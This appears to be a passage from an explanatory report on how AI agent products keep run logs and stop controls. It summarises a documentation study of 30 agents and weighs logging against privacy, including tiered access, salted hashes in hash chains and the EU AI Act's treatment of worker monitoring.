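Outsiders can't always tell whether a product keeps useful records. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents they studied. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), and for 56% of the entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

Ten of the 30 agents showed their reasoning and a detailed trace of their actions. Six more showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. For many of the enterprise products, public information didn't show whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they run autonomously. Some enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once.

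These figures describe documentation, and a product may have features that its public pages don't mention. The researchers didn't test the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of agents with their own safety reports, with four in its findings but only two in a case study. The index leaves out development toolkits and tools that only write code, so it doesn't show what a builder using LangGraph, for example, would disclose.

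A buyer could learn more about a product's records by asking for the complete log of one failed run.

### Whose data is in the log

Keeping detailed records conflicts with protecting privacy and confidential documents. The CV tool's trace would contain applicants' addresses and employment histories. Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs may count as personal data under EU law. Model providers also offer business customers services that don't store inputs or outputs. Providers can still check these requests as they arrive, but they have little to examine if someone reports a problem months later.

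Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and limiting how many records each person can see and in how much detail. Managers might get monthly totals, developers might get runs without names, and an investigator might get one complete run after giving a good reason. An independent person could decide on such requests, or representatives of the users could control access.

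Combined figures don't always protect people's privacy in small groups. If two developers each approve the same number of pages and their average time is 20 seconds per page, the one who averaged 30 seconds can work out that her colleague averaged 10.

A company may also have to delete an applicant's details while keeping the evidence that its log is intact. It can do this by storing the text separately and putting only the text's fingerprint in the hash chain, which stays unbroken when the text is deleted. If the text is short, such as a name, someone could guess names until one matched the fingerprint. To prevent this, the software should add a random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value with the text.

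The conflict is hardest to resolve for employees. Deployers can see everything their agents do, and Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over people's activities, information about the agents becomes information about the people. An employer could easily use approval records to see who works fastest. The AI Act classifies systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A company that fed its approval logs into such a system would take on duties that do not apply to the release-notes tool alone, including telling workers before using it.

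Deleting the approval times would prevent some of this monitoring but would remove the developer's best evidence that she had ten seconds to check a page. The company could instead withhold the times from her manager, allow access to them only after an incident, and give her the same access as the investigator.
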